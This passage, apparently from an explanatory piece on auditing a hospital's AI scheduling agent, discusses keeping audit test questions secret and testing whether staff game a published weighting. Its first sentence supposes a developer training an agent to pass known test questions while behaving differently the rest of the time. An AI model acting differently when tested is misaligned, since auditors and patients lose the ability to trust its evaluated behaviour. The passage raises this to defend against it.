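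A developer that knows the four test choices above could also train its agent to answer those correctly and behave differently the rest of the time. The auditor can publish the function but keep the test questions secret and change them each year. The hospital can also withhold the details of how it detects false reports, since patients don't need them to judge whether the weighting is fair.

Neither experiment showed people an agent's weighting, so the results don't indicate how common gaming would be. The hospital could test for gaming in one department by giving its schedulers the page a month before other departments get it, then checking whether the schedulers start marking more requests as urgent.
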